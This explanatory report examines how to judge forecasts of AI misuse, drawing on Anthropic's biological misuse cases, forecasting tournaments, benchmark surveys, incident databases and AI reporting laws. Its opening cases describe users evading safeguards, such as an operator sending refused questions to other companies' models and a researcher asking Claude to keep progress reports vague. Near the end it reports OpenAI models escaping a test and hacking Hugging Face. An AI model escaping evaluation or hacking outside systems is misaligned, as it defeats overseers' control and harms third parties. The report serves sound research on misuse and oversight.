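Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes five biological cases. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its product for biological weapons development. It did not name the institutions or countries involved.

| Type of case | What the safeguards did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A platform selling hidden access to dozens of scientists, with a funding request for work that could make a pathogen more dangerous | Blocked the requests | The operator returned within days of a ban and sent refused questions to other companies' models |
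| A researcher planning work of a similar kind over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help and limited uplift, in Anthropic's estimate |
| A reseller with more than a dozen customers, one of whom wanted a grant application for research on a dangerous class of pathogen | Let it through, since the stated aim was to weaken the pathogen | Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour |
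| A state-supported researcher designing toxic compounds, with medical aims | Largely did not intervene | Anthropic banned the account for use from a country it does not serve |
| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme, also in largely medical terms | Largely did not intervene | The same, after the researcher had asked Claude to keep progress reports vague |

Anthropic does not say that any of these people meant harm. All were working scientists, and the same research could lead to a vaccine, a medicine or a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", which goes further than the evidence. The article does report, however, that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. When Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found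 about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

So the cases don't show that the epidemic risk has risen, and they can't be used to score either panel's forecast. They are relevant to the 0.4% estimate's precautions, which the forecasters assumed would protect all frontier models. The first case is the most worrying, because a ban delayed the operator by only a few days and other companies' models answered questions that Claude would not. Safeguards at one company achieve little if its users can switch to a more permissive one.

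Anthropic concludes that filters cannot judge a scientist's intentions and that companies should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to verified users. This recommendation would also suit a company that wants to sell to verified laboratories, but the cases support it. Anthropic built its filters mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and none of the five cases involved a novice.

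## Forecasting tournaments and surveys

Forecasting tournaments and repeated surveys let researchers compare forecasters over a series of outcomes rather than a single one. The Forecasting Research Institute held the largest tournament on catastrophic risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts) were asked 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

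### What the 2022 tournament got wrong about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI systems went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
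| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought the progress that occurred was unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off. If we score the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so the four errors are not independent.

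The participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they were not uniformly pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate.

### Why simple rules beat individual forecasters

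The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The typical superforecaster or expert did not beat either algorithm, although both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The institute says the algorithms did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

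The no-change rule requires no insight, yet it can outscore a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten rare events a 10% chance, and the rule gives each of them 0%. If none happens, the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.01. If one happens, the rule gets 0.10 and the forecaster gets 0.09. The rule looks skilful in years when none of the events happens, but it gives no warning of the one that matters. It would also have been badly wrong about the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply.

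The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. An official who wants a short-run forecast should therefore probably start from the trend and ask forecasters for reasons to depart from it.

### Accurate forecasters did not agree about the long run

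The organisers hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on human extinction to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One reason may be that the two camps differed little on short-run questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Next year's results can't settle a disagreement about 2100 between people who make the same forecasts for next year. There were also only 38 questions, and most of them had nothing to do with AI.

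The superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks weaken their lower estimates of AI risk only where those estimates relied on slow progress. Someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control, and the benchmark results are not evidence against that view.

### The bioweapons questions

Some of the resolved questions were short-run ones about bioweapons. None of the unlikely events in the set occurred, so forecasters who gave a deadly attack a low probability will have scored well, as the no-change rule did.

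Three years without a bioweapon attack that kills at least 1,000 people barely distinguish optimists from pessimists, because both groups should have expected none in that time. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports forecasts of how many such attacks will occur by 2050. The biorisk experts' medians for states and other attackers add up to 3.4 attacks, and the superforecasters' to 2. If attacks come at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of none in three years is e^(−3*r*). Spread over 28 years, the experts' forecast implies a 70% chance of no such attack in the first three years, and the superforecasters' implies 81%.

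The participants also disagreed about how to set a base rate. Most counted only past attacks deadly enough to meet the question's threshold, which gave a rate of zero for most questions. The main exception was the question about a state attack that killed at least 1,000 people, where forecasters could point to Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Other participants wanted to include attempts and suspected attacks.

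The experts' answers to two questions are hard to reconcile. They gave a median 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period this century, compared with 4% for the superforecasters. Yet their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The first question's later deadline could explain part of the gap. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of another cause, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. Only 14 participants counted as biorisk experts, and eight were graduate students, so neither median is strong evidence of what the field thinks.

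### The 2025 survey and the hacking benchmark

At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year in AI, and 421 responded. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Most respondents came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. This group therefore seemed more likely than most to overestimate AI.

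| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to misuse. When the survey opened, the best AI score was 14 of the 40 puzzles (35%). The median respondent expected AI to solve about 25 by the end of the year, and it solved about 33.

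Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but on Cybench only 70% did. This suggests that respondents were somewhat overconfident in their forecasts about hacking. But all 130 ranges concerned the same outcome, so they are weaker evidence than 130 forecasts of different outcomes would be.

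Epoch AI infers two likely reasons for the miss from a few dozen respondents' explanations of their Cybench forecasts. Some respondents reasoned from the difficulty of the puzzles instead of extending the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because good results on a hacking test would attract scrutiny. This second group was wrong about what companies would publish but may have judged the technology correctly. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff who shared their forecasts did particularly well on Cybench, though two of them predicted scores that were too high on RE-Bench.

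Another forecast shows how much depends on which score forecasters take as the current record. *UK Ransomware forecasts*, published by the Swift Centre, gave a 39% chance that an AI would exceed 30% on Cybench by August 2025. It used 22.5%, or nine puzzles, as the best score so far. Three more puzzles would bring the score to 30%, and one forecaster noted that this could happen by pure chance. AI Digest's survey had started from 35%, already past the threshold. Several of the Swift Centre's forecasters also worried that nobody was updating the public leaderboard regularly, so an AI could pass the threshold without the question resolving as "yes".

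Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. In the 2022 tournament, too, long-term beliefs did not predict short-term accuracy.

### Would OpenAI raise its risk ratings?

The survey's respondents also forecast how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models, on a scale from low to critical. These questions are more closely related to misuse than questions about mathematics scores. The Brier scores below are calculated from the median forecasts.

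| Risk area and change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Eight people on the forecasting site Metaculus did better on the cybersecurity question, with a forecast of 85% in the site's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*.

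Epoch AI thinks respondents got the biological forecast wrong mainly because they underestimated uplift. To get OpenAI's "high" rating, a model had to either enable an expert to develop a novel threat or give meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training. Many respondents doubted that a model could do either. Epoch AI agrees with them about the first but thinks they were wrong about the second, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

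That verdict is too strong, because a rating is a company's decision and OpenAI had tightened its biological safeguards in July 2025 as a precaution. Epoch AI also compares the miss with *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, but the clearest error in that study was about the date of a test result. Respondents misjudged how OpenAI would rate its models, but the Active Site trial did not settle whether they also misjudged what a novice could do with one.

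The forecasting question about persuasion ended without an answer because OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025.

Respondents also misjudged the wider effects of AI, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The 2026 survey, which covers benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, closed to entries on 25 January 2026. Final results will not be available until the year ends.

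### A state-linked attack on infrastructure

RAND ran a public forecasting site until 2026, and one of its last questions was about AI misuse. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. A "yes" required an attack before 1 July 2026 that made substantial use of AI, measurably disrupted critical infrastructure in one of 19 G20 countries, and was credibly attributed to a state or a group with ties to one.

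Parts of this standard were easy to meet. Phishing messages written by AI counted as substantial use, and a two-hour outage or a loss of over $1 million counted as disruption. Other parts excluded much of what states do with AI. Spying did not count unless it disrupted operations, so a repeat of the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would not have counted. An attack on Ukraine would not have counted either, because Ukraine is outside the G20.

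The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the event did not happen. Its Brier score is (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016. Earlier forecasts did worse, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* makes it possible to calculate:

| Date | Crowd forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Mid-February 2026 | 15% | 0.0225 |
| Final forecast | 4% | 0.0016 |

The final score is 25 times better than January's, but the forecasters may not have become wiser, because less time was left for an attack as the deadline approached. About 135 days remained in mid-February, down from 170 on 12 January. If the risk was the same every day, a forecaster who began at 20% and learned nothing new should have moved to 1 − 0.8^(135/170), or about 16%, by mid-February. The crowd moved to 15%, so the passing of time can explain nearly all of that drop. The January score is a better measure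 of foresight, because most of the period was still ahead.

RAND has since closed the site. According to its RAND Forecasting Initiative archive, 298 of the 409 published questions received scores. At least one relevant question, on whether human bioengineering would cause a major outbreak among people, animals or plants before 2030, had a deadline well after the site closed. The crowd put the probability at 7% in the second half of 2025.

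### How few misuse questions have resolved

Metaculus has three more resolved questions about misuse. The earliest, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, dates from the 2018 midterms. The others are *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) and *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which also appears in the *AIA Forecaster* report.

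| Event | Crowd forecast | Forecasters | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake of a 2018 US candidate gets 2 million views | 20% | 81 | No | 0.04 |
| A politician in a G20 country blames an election loss on a deepfake before 2025 | 1% | 187 | No | 0.0001 |
| An AI cyberattack causes a $1 billion infrastructure disaster in a G20 country before 2025 | 1% | 84 | No | 0.0001 |
| A state-linked AI attack disrupts G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | 4% | 67 | No | 0.0016 |

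Someone who answered 0% every time would have beaten all of these excellent-looking scores. Four outcomes are also too few to show whether the probabilities were right. Assuming the events were independent, the chance of four "no" outcomes was about 75% if every forecast was exactly correct, and still about 33% if the true risk was three times as high in each case. A crowd that badly underestimated misuse could easily have the same record so far.

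Predictions without probabilities do not help much, because there is no number to score. For example, the annual State of AI Report predicted, without giving a probability, that an attack using AI would trigger an emergency international debate. Its page on the prediction recorded no such debate ahead of the official grading in October 2026.

Forecasters of AI capability, by contrast, have had clear results to check their forecasts against, and their most common serious error has been to underestimate progress. This error has continued since 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. New results arrived soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was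 substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters underestimated AI capability, yet the misuse questions passed uneventfully. This could be because attackers lack other things they need, as happened with phishing, because harm follows capability by a year or two, or because investigators often can't tell that an attacker used AI. The wording of the questions also matters, because all four were about dramatic or public events and none covered the ordinary fraud for which the evidence of AI misuse is strongest.

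### Open forecasts to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress in AI capabilities than the experts do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

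The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, that produced the panel's forecasts of harm. Several of these forecasts depend on how fast AI advances by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

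| Forecast | Median answers | Period ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | End of 2050 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | Experts: $25 billion (slow), $31 billion (rapid) | End of 2026 |
| The same for 2028 | Experts: $35 billion (slow), $50 billion (rapid) | End of 2028 |
| The same for 2031 | Experts: $46 billion (slow), $70 billion (rapid) | End of 2031 |
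| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Experts: 0.08% (slow), 1% (rapid) | 2030 |
| The same | Experts: 1% (slow), 5% (rapid) | 2050 |
| The same | Experts: 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) | 2100 |

For the first forecast, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, before the deadline. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 31% by then for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. But the event would not necessarily involve misuse. Panellists most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes, and less often named deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Judging warnings about misuse by the result will therefore require knowing the cause as well as the death toll.

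Small details of wording can decide how such questions resolve. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

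The cybercrime forecasts will produce the earliest useful evidence, and they look low. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and at that average growth rate of about 27% a year, they would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The experts' median is $70 billion even if AI progress is rapid, although they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, such as better protection at banks, but the 2022 tournament showed how hard it is for individual forecasters to be more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the trend.

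On the same trend, losses for 2026 would be about $26.5 billion, between the two medians for that year. The FBI will publish its figure long before anyone can tell which forecast to compare it with, because the slow and rapid scenarios are defined by what AI can do in 2030.

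## What incident records can and cannot show

Anyone will be able to check the cybercrime forecasts against the FBI's annual totals. Most other kinds of AI misuse have no official count, so readers have to judge forecasts about them from news stories, AI companies' accounts of what they stopped, and what victims choose to report. Each of these sources misses many cases, and the share it misses can change from year to year.

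### Counting news stories

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. People submit reports, and editors review them and file those about the same event under one number. Booth (2026) in TIME calls the database a crowd-sourced repository. RockCyber, a security firm, quotes the database's yearly totals from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. There were 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from 2023, and 362 in 2025, up another 55%.

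For 2026, the best guide is the number of new entries. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. Judging by the entry numbers, another 109 were added from February to April, and Atherton counted 148 from May to July. At the average pace of these nine months, a full year would bring about 490.

An entry's number reflects when an editor added it, and the event may be much older. Atherton warns that editors sometimes work through old reporting or search one subject systematically, which produces clusters of entries. The latest batch has a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo, but this is not evidence of a sudden AI crisis there. Totals for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out.

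The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that journalists report and the share of those that editors add to the records. If there are 1,000 events, journalists report 20% of them and editors add half of those, the count is 100. If journalists become more interested in AI and report 30%, the count rises to 150 even though the number of harmful events hasn't changed.

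The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger and more automated collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could have) and irrelevant events. The document puts the number of incidents and hazards at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, which would be about 3,700 or 11,000 a year. Even the lower figure is ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025, probably partly because the OECD includes hazards.

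The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases. Until it finishes, a comparison of 2024 with 2025 mixes cases sorted by two different methods. The OECD also adds articles to an event for only four days. It is likely to record later coverage as a separate event, so it may count a long-running scandal more than once.

The share of incidents in each category is no more reliable than the total count. In a classification of the AI Incident Database published by MIT, fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half. This fits the 2018 forecasts, but it may also reflect what gets reported, since a fake video of a politician is newsworthy while a phishing email written by AI looks like any other. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported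 by the media* tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage, and a theme's share can fall even when its number of cases rises.

The overlap between two collections of incidents could help show whether a rise in recorded cases reflects more harm or more reporting. Suppose one collection has 200 cases and another has 300, with 60 in both. The first includes 20% of the second's cases. If it also includes 20% of all cases, there were about 1,000 in total. If the collections grow the next year to 300 and 450, with 135 in common, the estimate is still 300 × 450 ÷ 135 = 1,000, so the rise came from better reporting. But both collections depend on news, so they include the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones, and the true total would be higher than the estimate.

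### What AI companies can see

Unlike journalists, AI companies can examine what a user asked and what the model did. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to find the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse. Both methods work best on the kinds of misuse that Anthropic already looks for. Anthropic has since used the study's results to widen its automated detection, so it might ban more accounts next year even if misuse stays the same.

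In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly. The company chose these cases because they were unusual, so the pattern can't be generalized to all cybercrime. Some details also come from the attackers. One group said it could remotely control electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

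Microsoft had already published a report in July 2026 on the method the Russian espionage group used to steal data from hotel guests. That outside report makes it harder to doubt that such attacks happened, but the account of how much of the work AI did still depends on Anthropic's records.

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer has no record of how it was used. Anthropic notes that free attack software now gives anyone many of the tools used in the suspected state campaign of 2025. If criminals run that software on open-weight models, commercial AI companies could report less misuse while the total grew. A company could at least measure misuse on its own service by checking a random sample of all conversations the same way every year.

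### Silent victims and missing evidence

The FBI got a rare measurement of under-reporting when it secretly gained access to the systems of the ransomware gang Hive in 2022. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had contacted law enforcement. If the same share applied to the 3,611 ransomware complaints of 2025, there would have been about 18,000 attacks. The national crime survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of the public about their experiences, has found an even lower reporting rate for fraud, with fewer than one in seven cases reaching the authorities.

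Under-reporting distorts trends less than totals. If one victim in five always complained, complaints would grow at the same rate as attacks. But the share of victims who blame AI is unlikely to stay constant. As more people learn that software can clone a voice, more victims will tell the FBI that AI was involved, whether or not it was.

The best evidence that an attacker used AI is a log of the attacker's requests, which usually only the AI company has. Investigators can also seize the attacker's computer or find, as Google did in 2025, that a piece of malware contacts a language model. Polished writing and speed are much weaker evidence, because a well-educated criminal may have written the message and an ordinary script can steal data very quickly.

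Even a log may point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes hackers who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The log showed that someone had used AI, but the account belonged to the innocent company.

### Would the attack have happened anyway?

Suppose investigators prove that a gang used AI in 100 frauds, and that it would have committed 70 of them anyway with hired writers. All 100 frauds support a forecast that criminals would use AI, but only 30 support a forecast that AI would increase fraud. Most of the evidence on AI misuse shows that criminals used AI, but people often cite it as evidence that AI increased crime.

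Anthropic tries to assess uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but its logs only record what attackers did with AI. The company writes that some of the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may well be true, but it is an expert's judgement that can't be checked against the logs.

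Better evidence would have to come from comparisons. Randomised trials, like Active Site's laboratory study of novices, measure AI's effect on a task but not on crime. A gang's seized accounts could show whether it attacked more people, or employed fewer, after it started using AI. Researchers could also track a group's attacks after an AI company bans it. If the attacks stop for months, AI was probably important to them, but a pause of a few days would show only that the group could replace that service.

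Scam reports can also be compared by language, because the 2018 report predicted that AI would let attackers target people whose language they don't speak. In an invented example, reported scams in English rise from 1,000 to 1,300 over two years while scams in Finnish rise from 100 to 260. At the English growth rate, Finnish scams would have reached only 130, so the other 130 are a rough estimate of how many AI's fluency in Finnish added. The estimate would be too low if AI had also increased the English total, and too high if, say, a gang of Finnish speakers had started up in the same two years.

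### When a warning changes the outcome

Defenders of the election warnings argued that the warnings had prevented the harm. A forecast can fail because people believed it and acted on it, but anyone whose forecast has failed can make the same argument.

The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900, causing failures in banking, power and transport. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion to prevent this. The date passed with few serious failures.

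The fault was real. Programmers repeatedly found it when they tested their systems, and it did harm where they missed it. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare for the Year 2000 computer bug and did not suffer the predicted disasters. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that the experience of those who had done little showed that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the effort answer that such countries used the same commercial software, which its makers had already repaired, and often depended less on computers.

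That answer is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't justify the worst predictions. The evidence suggests that unrepaired systems would have produced many scattered faults, some of them serious, and that people could have fixed a lot of them afterwards. Large banks are the hardest case to judge because nearly all of them repaired their systems, so there is no unrepaired bank to compare them with.

Several tests help to distinguish a warning that worked from one that was wrong:

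- Harm should appear where the safeguard was missing, as it did in Sheffield.
- The safeguard should have been in place before the harm was due, and should have been capable of preventing it.
- There should be traces of the averted harm, such as repaired faults or blocked attempts of the predicted kind.
- Ideally, the forecaster gave separate probabilities in advance, with and without the safeguard.

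The Forecasting Research Institute's biological study meets the last test, because its experts put the annual risk at 1.25% without the precautions and 0.4% with them. The 2018 report meets it only partly, because it did not specify in advance which defences would count as adequate.

The first test works much better for common harms than for rare ones. If one country's banks check for cloned voices and a similar country's banks don't, a difference in fraud losses could show up within a year or two. With epidemics, even a decade without safeguards might teach us little. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is about 88% at an annual risk of 1.25%, and about 97% at the experts' baseline of 0.3%. So if open-weight models with no effective safeguards reach dangerous biological abilities and no epidemic follows for ten years, that will be only slight evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

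### What the reporting laws have produced

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act doesn't require the Office to publish those reports. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

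California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

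The reports have so far given forecasters no public totals, and they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the cases and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

The summary may also be very short, because few events qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An ordinary voice-cloning fraud would fall far below that threshold. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers also narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

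The limits of incident records became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it. The company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

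In November, Newsom's office recommended broader incident reporting in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the Legislature agrees, the number of reported incidents will probably jump in the first year simply because developers will have to report more kinds of events.
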